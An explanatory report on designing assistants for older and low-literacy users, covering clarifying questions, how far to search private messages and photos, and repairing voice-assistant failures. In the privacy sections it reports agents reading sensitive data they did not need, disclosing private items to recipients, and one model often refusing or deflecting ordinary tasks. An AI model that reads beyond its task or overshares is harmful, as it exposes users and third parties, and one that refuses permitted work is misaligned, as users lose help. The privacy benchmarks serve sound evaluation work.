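Open questions work well for things people know by heart, such as a name or a day. *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009) describes an appointment system that Zajicek and colleagues tested with six older adults. The system asked short questions beginning with words like "when" and "where" instead of reading out lists. Four people booked an appointment on their own and a fifth managed with help. Their main difficulties were speech recognition errors and unhelpful attempts to recover from them.

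Options are better when the person might not know the right term, because recognising a word is easier than coming up with it. In another of the diary problems, an iPad showed "Privacy Warning" under the name of a Wi-Fi network. GPT-4o asked whether the network was at home, at work or in a public place. The person could answer "Home" without knowing anything about Wi-Fi security.

If the list leaves out the true answer, some people will choose the closest option, so the list should usually end with "or something else". Pu and colleagues also count multiple-choice questions as a fault when the assistant needs a detailed answer. A useful compromise is an open question with examples, such as "What type of phone do you have? For example, an iPhone or a Samsung."

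### How many options

Some design guidelines for spoken menus have recommended at most two options, others four or seven, often on the grounds that older people have less working memory. Wolters and colleagues tested this advice in the Edinburgh appointment experiment. Each of the nine booking systems offered one, two or four options at a time, and either confirmed each choice separately, repeated it in the next question or moved on without confirming it. The analysis covered 24 of the older people and all 24 younger ones.

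Shorter menus didn't help. Older people booked with the right health professional 91% of the time, whichever system they used. About five minutes later, they remembered the appointment equally well after short and long menus, scoring an average of 6.3 out of 7. Even people with the lowest working memory scores got no benefit from fewer options. Shorter menus did make the conversations longer, as the older group's median number of turns shows (a turn is one stretch of speech by either side):

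| Options at a time | Each choice confirmed separately | Choice repeated in the next question | Choices not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

This is probably because people didn't have to remember the options. They had a timetable in front of them and only had to listen for a time when they were free. Wolters and colleagues cite a similar result from Commarford and colleagues, who found that people with less working memory did worse with shorter menus. Huguenard and colleagues found that short menus helped at first, but the longer conversation cancelled out the benefit because people forgot what they had heard earlier.

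These results don't rule out a benefit for people with serious memory problems. Scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also excluded two participants, aged 75 and 81, who couldn't complete the working memory test. And comparing options takes more memory than spotting a free slot. Someone choosing between four phone contracts has to remember the first while listening to the fourth.

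*Query Clarification in Voice Search* (Bahrami, 2018) recommends offering three options. In the study, 14 people asked a mock-up on Amazon's Alexa ambiguous questions, such as how to make a B-52, which is both a cocktail and a bomber. It offered three short meanings, three long ones, five meanings, or broad categories. The participants weren't selected for age, and the study measured how much they liked each method rather than whether they remembered the options.

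Two to four short options therefore seem reasonable for a spoken question. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option makes sense mainly when the speech recogniser can reliably handle only "yes" and "no".

### Spoken or shown

People can reread options on a screen, but they usually have to ask to hear spoken options again. Wolters and colleagues cite a study by Sharit and colleagues in which older people did better with telephone menus when they had a diagram of the menu's structure. Hearing, working memory and selective attention predicted how well they did, and once the researchers took those into account, age made no difference.

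An assistant on a phone can speak the options and show them at the same time, which accommodates most difficulties with hearing, memory or reading. For the Maria question, it could ask "Your sister, or Maria at the pharmacy?" while showing a photo of the sister and a picture of the pharmacy. The courier who can't read can tap a picture, and the retired teacher can look again if she misses a word. A person who can't see the screen well needs to hear every option, so "Which of these?" isn't enough.

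### One question or several

Models often ask for several distinct things in one question. In the study by Pu and colleagues, these compound questions were the main reason that poor question quality was the most common fault. The judge found quality problems in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked a question, and in 45 to 77% of such runs for the other four models.

But for most of the models, these faults were hardly more common in failed runs than in all runs with a question. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 62% and 63%. This may be because the simulated user could read and answer every part of a long question. The study therefore shows that models often ask compound questions, but not that those questions cause failures.

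The argument against asking older people two-part questions is based on how conversation works. A person asked "What phone do you have, and does it happen in other apps?" may answer only "Yes, it does", and the assistant then has to ask about the phone again. The person also has to remember the second part while answering the first.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that a coding agent's success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of questions the simulated user could answer fell. They trained a small model, Clariti, to ask relevant, answerable questions. The agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs with no questions, 36.8% with Clariti's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. The last two results are effectively tied, with a difference of three bugs, but Clariti asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug report and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

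Even Clariti's questions had an answer in the full report only 37% of the time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues believe that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent receives. When they left answerability out of the training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often (34%), and the agent's success rate with those was 29.6%, so answerability probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

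Pu and colleagues' results also suggest that the first questions help the most. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either very busy or waiting to help. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 percentage points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions therefore raised the score about half as much per question as the first 124.

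The software results may not fully apply to older and low-literacy users, who may be unable to answer questions that programmers find easy. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to ask for something the user can share, a precise value, a small piece of information, or the result of an action the user can perform. One of their examples is "Which Python version?", which a programmer can look up in seconds. "Which Android version?" is just as precise, but someone who has never opened the settings menu may not know where to look. Asking for an error report is similar to asking for a screenshot, which few of the diary writers sent even though the researchers had shown them how to record their screens.

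The simulated user could also consult the full bug report and answer five written questions at once. In a spoken conversation with someone who has memory problems, extra questions could well stop helping sooner. Asking people for something they can see or try is the part of the advice most likely to carry over, because it relies least on technical knowledge.

Sharifi and colleagues' limit of three questions is a sensible maximum, but an assistant should usually ask them one at a time so that it can skip any that an earlier answer makes unnecessary. If the person says "I don't know", the assistant should accept that, as the system did in the wolf video example, and try something else instead of repeating the question.

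### Confirming the answer

The booking systems in the Edinburgh experiment confirmed choices either explicitly or implicitly. Explicit confirmation was a separate question, such as "You would like to see the occupational therapist. Is that correct?" Implicit confirmation was done by mentioning the occupational therapist again while asking about the day.

Explicit confirmations made no measurable difference to whether people booked correctly or remembered the appointment, but they lengthened the older group's conversations to a median of 22 turns, compared with 12.5 when the system didn't confirm choices along the way.

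This result isn't a good reason to stop reading answers back. A hidden person did the listening in all nine systems, so there were few recognition errors for a confirmation to catch. Every system also read the whole appointment back at the end. The experiment shows that one confirmation at the end can be enough when the system recognises speech accurately. Checking matters more with a speech recogniser like FormBharo's, which got about one form field in 13 wrong. Wolters and colleagues recommend explicit confirmation when the recogniser has low confidence or when the user wants it.

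Implicit confirmation is quicker, but people can miss an error in it because they are already thinking about the next question. If they notice, they may object at length and overpronounce each word, which can make speech recognition worse. Implicit confirmation suits details that are easy to change later, but the assistant should stop and ask about a payment or a dose of medicine.

The final read-back should describe the result in terms the person can check. "Sending the cake picture to your sister Maria" is better than a file name and a phone number. The listener may lose track if the assistant reads back a long form all at once, so it should pause after every few answers.

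A friendly tone makes clarification more pleasant but may not make it more accurate. Bahrami also tested ways of correcting a misremembered detail with 12 participants, and recommends a positive opening such as "You probably mean" over an apology. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, reports that people are more satisfied when clarifying questions are worded positively. It also cites a study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when the results got no better, so a question shouldn't be judged by satisfaction alone. "You probably mean your sister" is pleasant to hear but may be harder to contradict than "Your sister, or someone else?"

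### Rewriting a poor question

The woman with the enormous screen is based on the 61-year-old in the diary study whose phone had "blown up so huge". A helper fixed it "by just clicking on it", which doesn't show whether the magnifier was on or she had only enlarged a picture or page. Suppose she asks for help from another device, so the assistant can't see the phone. The question could improve in stages:

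1. **"Which device, operating system version and app are you using?"** This asks for three things, two of them in technical terms, and none of the answers would show what had become enlarged.
2. **"Which phone and app are you using?"** The version probably won't change the first thing to try, so the assistant can leave it out. But she had only just come back to the phone and may not know which app is open.
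3. **"What can you see on the screen?"** This asks about the symptom and needs no technical words. She may just say "It's huge", which she has already told the assistant.
4. **"Is everything too big, or only one picture or page?"** The two options correspond to the two likely causes. But if the magnifier is on, she can see only part of the screen and may not be able to tell.
5. **"Look at the top of the screen. Can you see the time, and is it the usual size?"** She can answer this by looking, without remembering what she was doing or knowing what a magnifier is.

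The last version still has two parts, both about the same small spot on the screen. In a spoken conversation, the assistant could first ask whether she can see the time, and ask about its size only if she says yes. If the time is its usual size, the magnifier probably isn't on, and she can try pinching to shrink the picture or page. If the time is huge or missing, the magnifier is more likely to be on, although some apps hide the time when they show a photo.

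The type of phone matters only at this point, because iPhones and Android phones have different ways of turning the magnifier off. The assistant can ask, "Is there a picture of an apple on the back?" If a case covers the back, she can read out the name on the box or describe what appears when the phone starts up. If it's an iPhone, she can then tap the screen twice with three fingers, which does no harm if the guess is wrong.

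## Decide how far to look into messages and photos

Searching someone's contacts, messages and photos can spare them a question, which helps most when they find questions hard to answer. But a search can turn up far more than the request needs, and much of it will be about other people. For example, the sister who asked for the cake picture may have written about her blood tests in the next message.

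If the owner can answer easily, asking is usually better than opening anything sensitive. If they can rarely answer, a wider search may be the only way to avoid a bad guess. But the search also exposes the sister, who didn't agree to it.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, rather than on whether it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem keeps their privacy, but loses it if the doctor tells the patient's employer.

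Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, list the five parameters that the theory uses to describe a flow of information. Suppose a friend, Rosa, writes to the phone's owner that she has cancer:

- The subject is the person the information is about, in this case Rosa.
- The sender is also Rosa.
- The recipient is the owner.
- The type of information is a medical diagnosis.
- The transmission principle is the condition on which she shared it, which is that her friend will keep it private.

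If the assistant opens Rosa's message while looking for the picture, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the information has a new recipient and is used for an errand that has nothing to do with Rosa. How much this matters depends on what happens to the information next. A phone that searches its own storage and discards what it doesn't need hardly changes who knows about the diagnosis. If a company keeps the text and lets its staff review it, strangers may read it. If the assistant mentions the cancer in the message to Maria, it has clearly broken Rosa's confidence.

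The same analysis works when the owner's daughter posts a picture of her four-year-old son in the family chat. The boy is the subject, his mother is the sender, and the unspoken condition is that the picture is for the family. Forwarding it to the owner's sister fits that condition, but forwarding it to the pharmacy doesn't. Software that groups photos by face also creates a new type of information, a record of who the boy is and where he has been. Neither Rosa nor the boy agreed to any of this, and the owner can't agree for them.

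The theory compares a flow of information with an existing norm, but *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory doesn't determine what the norm should be. People have long-standing habits about whether to show a friend's letter to a spouse, but they have had only a few years to decide whether to show it to an assistant.

### Six searches for one picture

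Suppose the phone has two Marias and 14 photos from Sunday. That gives 2 × 14 = 28 readings of "Send Maria the picture from Sunday", leaving aside the choice of app. The assistant could widen its search in six stages:

1. It uses only the words and the screen. An open photo would probably settle which picture the owner meant, but the owner is on the home screen, so all 28 readings remain.
2. It reads the two contact labels, "Maria (sister)" and "Maria, pharmacy". People rarely send holiday snaps to a pharmacy, so it can set aside 14 readings as unlikely.
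3. It checks when the owner took each photo. Many are seconds apart, because the owner pressed the button several times at each scene. Almost any shot of a scene would do, so the 14 photos come down to five choices.
4. It looks at the sister's messages since Sunday morning. There are three. One asks for "the one with the cake", which leaves one choice once the assistant has checked which scene has a cake in it. The other two are about her blood tests.
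5. It reads the whole conversation with her, which goes back six years. One choice remains, as before.
6. It has standing access to all messages, emails and photos, and has already built up a picture of the owner's family and habits. One choice still remains.

Stages 2 and 3 rule out 23 of the 28 readings without opening any message. The assistant can usually stop looking at that point, start a message to the sister, show the five pictures and let the owner tap one. Stage 4 rules out the last four alternatives but exposes the blood tests, so it makes sense mainly when the owner can't see the pictures well or doesn't know which one she wanted. Stages 5 and 6 expose much more and add nothing for this request.

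The numbers are invented, and other requests would turn out differently. For example, an assistant can't tell what "Send Maria what she asked for" refers to without reading her messages. A search also has to fit the way people write. Searching for "photo" would miss "the one with the cake", so limiting the search by sender and date works better here.

The search tool determines whether stage 4 stays narrow. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test for agents, includes a chat search that returns whole messages along with the list of matches. An agent using it to check whether a message exists would also receive the message's contents.

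Ordinary software can also do some of the work before a language model receives any data. In *AskWearables* (2026), language models answered questions about data from users' wearable devices. Sending the full 45-day record took a median of 11,630 characters per question, compared with 934 when software first computed the relevant facts. No model was significantly more accurate with the full record. The difference in length would be smaller with a shorter record. The same approach would work for photos. The phone can sort them by time and give the model a list of five scenes.

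### Agents read too much

Agents often don't choose the narrow search even when it is available. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents read, whether or not they passed it on. The researchers gave ten agents 1,182 tasks that they could complete using only information the researchers had approved in advance. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results. It could request just those two fields or the whole patient record, which included a national identity number and home address.

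The agents read sensitive information they didn't need in between 7% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 52% (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more of it. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, completing 86% of tasks and reading too much in 21%. Adding a privacy instruction lowered the rate for all five models the researchers tried it on, but by less than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 48% to 36%.

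Zhang and colleagues counted information as unnecessary if it was useful only for confirmation. That is reasonable when the request is clear, but when someone asks an assistant to send a picture to Maria, confirming which Maria they mean is part of the task. The right limit is therefore harder to set for an underspecified request, and this test doesn't show how well agents would find it.

### AgentCIBench and vague requests

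*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested what agents disclose to other people. Its test, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios set in six mock apps, including a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and a shop. Each scenario has an everyday request, a recipient, items the agent must include and items it must leave out. In 75 scenarios, the difficulty is an underspecified request, such as "summarise my list" or "send the open tabs". The agent received the apps' contents as text and had to produce one message, calendar event or note.

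Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something they shouldn't have in more than half of the scenarios, and the average rate was 67.9%. Goel and Gurevych give separate results on underspecified requests for six agents:

| Agent | Disclosed too much, underspecified requests | Disclosed too much, all scenarios | Refused or deflected | Included everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.3% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 81.2% |
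| GPT-5.4 | 18.7% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.3% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 100.0% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the recipient needed and among the worst at leaving out the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 did well at both, so a helpful agent doesn't have to overshare. GPT-5.4 looks safer than it is because it often produced nothing. Without refusals, its overall rate was 32.4%. Goel and Gurevych describe the rates in the first column as excluding refusals, but those rates add up to the overall rates, which include refusals.

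These percentages are too high to use as estimates for everyday life. The researchers built the test by searching for scenarios in which other agents had completed the task and disclosed too much. They recommend using the results to compare agents. Newer models have also come out since.

Some of the marking is debatable too. In one scenario, a colleague, Nora, wants a status update, and the user asks the agent to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 unfinished items, including ones about the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner. A human assistant would probably guess that Nora only wanted the work items, but the agent did follow the user's words. Someone who keeps one list for everything could easily make this request. If the agent showed them the message before sending it, they could remove the personal items.

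### What the defences cost

Staab and colleagues designed PrivacyFlow to check an agent's plan before the agent acts. A planning model first rates how sensitive the requested information is. It then lists each piece of information the plan would use, where it came from and who would receive it. It also works out what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know. If the plan breaks a norm, the model can leave out a detail, make it vaguer, block the action or ask the user. A second model then carries out the approved plan.

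The researchers tested this on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, mostly involving email, calendars and notes. A sequence failed the privacy test if it had even one leak.

| Model | Sequences with no detected leak, without → with PrivacyFlow | Average task score, without → with PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 |
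| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.892 → 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 |

The privacy gains are large, but DeepSeek lost about a fifth of its task score. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost little, though it took almost four times as long to run. Many of its new failures were incomplete actions, such as a message that omitted an important detail.

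How often PrivacyFlow consulted the user also varied by model, from 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. An assistant that asks permission in nine tasks out of ten would be exhausting for someone who finds questions hard. The simulated user in this test approved most plans, so the results don't show how well real people would cope.

PrivacyFlow also does little to stop an assistant from reading more than it needs. The agent could search the mailbox freely, and the test counted only information that left the agent. PrivacyFlow might stop Maria from learning about Rosa's cancer, but the assistant could still read about it.

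A simpler defence did well in AgentCIBench. On three models, Goel and Gurevych told the agent to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. Excluding refusals, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of outputs that included everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also had a separate model remove private items from finished drafts. This cut leaks too, but only 22.5% of outputs were still complete, because the filter had no information about the task.

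Staab and colleagues found a much smaller effect from a plain instruction to protect the user's privacy, which changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points. Their instruction was more general, and their agents had to find the relevant information themselves over several tasks. Either difference could explain the smaller effect.

Two other defences change what the agent sends. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes unneeded personal data from the requests an agent makes to its tools. It completed every test task, while a stricter checker completed only 3% and left only slightly less data exposed. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that messages kept 98.5% of their usefulness when the model replaced a private detail with a plausible false one, and 86.6% when it left the detail out. An assistant shouldn't make up details for someone who can't check the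 message, because they wouldn't know what false information they had sent.

Limiting what the agent can read requires a barrier outside the model. Thornton and colleagues put a fixed set of rules between a model and a clinic's documents, so that the model received only what the person asking was allowed to see. The rules worked as written on all 2,520 combinations of person and document. But language models used to decide who should have access to each document reproduced the correct list for as few as 23% of them.

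A phone could apply the same idea by giving the model only the sister's messages since Sunday, even if the model requests more. A person should set that limit, and some of the user's requests will fail because the answer lies outside it.

### What Google and Apple let their assistants read

Google and Apple make the operating systems on most smartphones, and both have developed assistants that can search personal data. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence in the United States. The feature lets its Gemini assistant draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. At the launch, Google vice-president Josh Woodward described a typical use in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026). He was queuing at a tyre shop, he writes, when Gemini found the number plate of the family minivan in a photo.

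Personal Intelligence is off by default. In the version for US subscribers, Google showed eligible people a card where they could choose "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect". To include Google Photos, they also had to turn on face grouping and select their own face. Once people opted in, the feature was on in every new chat unless they switched it off for that chat.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini's phone apps can also collect call and message logs, contacts and screen content, depending on the phone's permissions. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, but if human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Turning off the Keep Activity setting reduces storage to 72 hours unless the user sends feedback, but the subscriber version of Personal Intelligence didn't work with that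 setting off.

Woodward wrote that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's inbox or photo library. But if Keep Activity is on, Google does train its models on summaries, excerpts and inferences from the emails and photos Gemini uses to answer, according to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*. Google first takes steps to reduce personal information, but the "summary" of a short email may be the whole email, so much of a two-line note from Rosa could end up in the training data. Human reviewers also see some of these summaries and excerpts.

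Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, with a public beta to follow later in the year. The assistant can search messages, emails and photos. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which Siri searched a user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies while planning a party. The index it searches stays on the device, but some requests go to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises not to store personal data there or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and has invited outside experts to check this. The software developer Simon Willison says some of the models run in Google's data centres, so the promise also covers machines that Apple doesn't own.

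Apple's design exposes less to the company than Google's does, but many people can't use it yet. Siri AI launches in English, needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and won't initially be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It can search other companies' apps only if their developers add support. If the sister asked for the cake picture in an app without that support, Siri wouldn't find her message.

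Broad access doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation either. Woodward acknowledges that Gemini may misunderstand changes in relationships, such as a divorce. An assistant that works out who "my husband" is from old photos could send a picture to the user's ex-husband.

### The law and other people's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. When a company relies on consent, the consent must be specific, informed and freely given. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the phone's owner generally doesn't break it by searching messages from a friend. A company that processes those messages still has to comply.

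Data minimisation is hard to apply to a spoken request, partly because the assistant has to work out from ordinary language what data the task requires. "Send Maria the picture", for example, doesn't specify which data the assistant needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the semantic boundary problem. The paper also argues that routine click-to-consent screens weaken data minimisation, since a company can collect far more than it needs once someone has clicked.

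Google doesn't ask Rosa for consent. In Europe, when a user asks Gemini to do something like summarise an email from a named contact, Google processes the contact's data on the basis of "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require the contact's consent. Unlike the phone's owner, Rosa has no settings page. She may have a right to object, but she would first have to know that her friend had connected an assistant to the mailbox.

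### Can a written screen inform someone who reads with difficulty?

Google's privacy notice is too long for many people with low literacy. In the OECD survey, adults at Level 1 could find information on a page of up to a few hundred words, but the notice and its attached questions run to several thousand. The card that offers "Connect all" is short enough for many of these adults, but someone who reads only the card won't learn about human review or training. A person who can't read the card may tap the largest button, or the one a relative who manages the account tells them to tap.

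When the assistant first needs the data, it should give a short spoken explanation, such as "I can look at your sister's messages since Sunday to find out which picture she wants. Shall I?" This is better than reading the notice aloud, which would spare people the reading but take just as many words. The GDPR allows companies to use icons and, if the person asks, to give privacy information orally. A developer could check whether the explanation worked by asking people afterwards what they think the assistant can see.

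But even clear prompts may not protect people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US adults, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, including reading private messages, went beyond what the day's tasks required. The prompts described each action in plain language. One group approved or denied every action, and a second decided only the cases a model passed to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

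For private information, 23 of the 35 people in the third group chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". When the assistant then asked those 23 whether it could read their private messages, 17 agreed (74%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that decided every action. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the most protective people in the third group had chosen "never" and didn't see the prompt. Counting all 35, the assistant read the messages of 19 people (54%), which is still a higher share than in the group that decided every action.

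The participants judged a simulation, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be about their own messages. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. The study covered adults of all ages and didn't test reading ability. People who read with difficulty might approve more requests because they don't understand them, or fewer because they are suspicious. Some older people, like the man quoted in AARP's report, are wary.

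### Standing access or permission each time

The best argument for broad standing access is that some people can't manage repeated decisions. Someone with memory problems could agree once, on a good day, with time to discuss it and someone they trust beside them. The assistant could then find the cake picture without asking them to remember Sunday. Frequent permission requests also cause privacy fatigue, in which people stop paying attention and lose real control over their data (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, 2025).

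However, people who grant standing access can't know what the assistant will later search or why. Standing access also covers every message that friends send in the future, so an agent that overshares can reveal much more. "Can I look at your sister's messages since Sunday?" is easier to judge than "Can I use your messages to help you?" because the person can picture what the assistant will see. But Yan's results suggest that many people will approve even an unnecessary request.

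One possible compromise is for the assistant to reuse a person's earlier decisions. Flemings and colleagues built a system that applies a past decision when it logically covers the new case, and asks the person when it doesn't. If someone has agreed to give a bank their full social security number to open an account, the system can infer that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. The system was better than a language model given a list of past decisions at recognising data sharing that people would approve. But if someone says yes without understanding the question, the system could wrongly approve later sharing because of that answer.

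For most people, it makes sense to base access on how much each kind of data reveals. The assistant could always have access to contact labels and photo times, since they reveal comparatively little and help it resolve many requests. It should need permission for each search of message contents, and the phone itself should enforce limits on the sender and dates. The assistant should then discard what it didn't use and tell the owner where it looked, as in "I found this in your sister's message from Sunday evening."

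Someone who can't answer permission questions may need to give the assistant broader ongoing access. That access should still exclude conversations unrelated to the tasks they need help with, and it should expire unless they renew it. Otherwise, a person who agreed to let the assistant find family photos could still be sharing Rosa's messages with it years later.

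## Notice a failure and repair it

An assistant that asks sensible questions and looks in the right places will still get some requests wrong. With the voice assistants older people have used at home, the user has nearly always had to notice and correct the mistake.

Repairing a failure can take several attempts. When a medicine reminder rang on a 73-year-old woman's Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs Alexa, she told it that she had taken her medicine. Alexa replied that it didn't know that. She said it again, beginning with "Yes", and got nearly the same reply. Next she tried "Cancel medicine". Alexa took this as a request to delete an event, couldn't find one with that name and asked for its date or time. Finally she said "Cancel the alert", and the ringing stopped.

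Alexa recognized her words correctly throughout. Anyone in the room would have understood her first sentence, but Alexa didn't connect it with the reminder that was ringing. The first two replies gave her no clue what to change, so she had to guess. Her third attempt sounded more like a computer command and made things worse by starting a different task.

### One request in four

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded that exchange in a Johns Hopkins University study, *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. They put an Echo Dot in each of 15 homes for four weeks. The 19 residents were aged 66 to 94, and none reported memory problems.

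Alexa's logs are a poor record of failures because they leave out requests the device never picked up and whatever the person mutters afterwards. The researchers therefore built a recorder that started when the device's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went off. They collected 2,552 exchanges, each a single request and its response, and 632 of them (25%) went wrong.

| Source of the error | Errors | Fixed by the next attempt |
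|---|---|---|
| Alexa, after hearing the words correctly | 406 | 20% |
| Speech recognition | 154 | 32% |
| The user | 72 | 39% |

The most common error was misreading the user's intent, which happened 204 times. In another 130 cases, Alexa heard the request but said it couldn't help. The speech errors included 69 requests that Alexa didn't hear at all, 40 that it transcribed wrongly and 29 that it heard only in part. In 49 of the 72 user errors, the person said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa".

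Of 251 reminder requests, 88 failed, even though reminders should be among the easiest jobs for an assistant. In 69 of these failures, the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. People often said "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa required a phrase such as "Stop", "Cancel" or "I'm done".

An assistant could fix most of this by considering what is happening when the person speaks. If an alarm is ringing, "Thank you" almost certainly means the person has heard it, but it doesn't mean they have taken the medicine. The assistant should stop the noise after either "Thank you" or "I took my medicine", but record the dose only after the second.

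### Two recovery rates

Mahmood and colleagues report that people recovered from either 25% or 46% of errors, depending on how repeated attempts are counted. The woman with the medicine reminder ran into three errors before her fourth sentence worked. She fixed one error out of three if each failed attempt counts separately, or one out of one if all her attempts count as a single problem.

For the whole study, the first method gives 160 recoveries from 632 errors (25%), and the second gives 160 from 346 separate problems (46%). The other 286 errors happened while someone was trying to fix an earlier one, so nearly half of all errors were failed repairs.

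The total behind the 46% also includes 108 problems that nobody tried to fix. Some of those needed no repair, as when Alexa woke up by accident. People tried again at least once with the other 238 and eventually solved 160 (67%).

The first new attempt worked in 107 of 238 cases (45%), the second in 26 of 88 (30%), and the third in 15 of 44 (34%). These figures suggest that an assistant should try something different after one failed repair, instead of inviting the person to keep trying. They don't prove that repeated attempts make things worse, because easy problems drop out early.

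After an error, people mostly repeated themselves, which is sensible if Alexa got the words wrong. But Alexa had recognized the words correctly in nearly two-thirds of the errors, so repeating them was unlikely to help. When Alexa said it couldn't handle a request, the next attempt succeeded only 11% of the time.

Alexa started the repair in only 29 of the 632 cases (under 5%). Its success rate was notably higher than the users', but this somewhat overstates its ability to repair failures. Alexa mainly stepped in when a request was incomplete and it could ask for the missing part, which is easier than repairing a misunderstanding.

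Practice didn't help much. The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, and people got no better at recovering. They may have tried more difficult requests as they grew more confident, which would hide some learning, but there is little sign of this in the reminders.

### When rewording fails

Many people give up after a few failed attempts. *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use* (Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater, 2020) studied seven people aged 65 to 83 who kept an Echo Dot at home for three weeks. All of them used a computer, smartphone or tablet less than once a day, if at all. They said they usually repeated a failed command two or three times before giving up.

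Alexa gave users the same kind of response whether it had misheard them or couldn't answer, so they couldn't tell whether it was worth trying again. A person who hears "Sorry, I don't know that" may try five wordings of a request that Alexa can't fulfill.

Some people give up on a whole feature. One woman asked Alexa to tell her when it was six o'clock, and it didn't recognise this as a reminder because she hadn't said "remind". She also couldn't cancel an appointment by voice, and she decided not to set reminders at all. Across the seven homes, people set 26 reminders, 18 of them in the first week.

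Even so, all seven said at the end that the device was easy to use and that they wanted to keep using it. It may well have been easy compared with a computer. A developer who asked only whether people liked the device would have missed most of these failures.

Two of the seven said they had learned to phrase things differently, one of them by being less wordy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat error rate in the Johns Hopkins homes, since people can feel more skilled without making fewer errors. Pradhan and colleagues couldn't check whether errors had fallen, because their logs didn't contain Alexa's replies.

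Health questions are harder because a person may reword the question, get an answer and still not have what they need. In *An Empirical Study of Older Adult's Voice Assistant Use* (Brewer, Pierce and colleagues, 2022), 35 people aged 65 or over used a voice assistant to explore scenarios about flu, migraine and high blood pressure. They expected something like a human conversation, and the exchanges broke down when the assistant couldn't provide one. They often reworded their questions when the topic was complex. In the Johns Hopkins homes, 56% of the 43 health questions ran into an error.

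In a separate survey of 201 older adults, Brewer and colleagues found that people used voice assistants to confirm health information and showed signs of distrusting the assistants. Some distrust protects people, but only if they have somewhere else to check. One woman in the three-week study wanted to compare Alexa's answers with what she found on her computer, but never did because the computer was too slow and needed repair.

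Other people add explanations that the assistant can't use. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on a 20-week trial of spoken medicine reminders with seven pairs, each with an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. About 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. People told the device about their pill organisers or a change in their schedule, or asked whether it was sure they hadn't already taken the medicine. The device couldn't use what they told it or explain why it had spoken.

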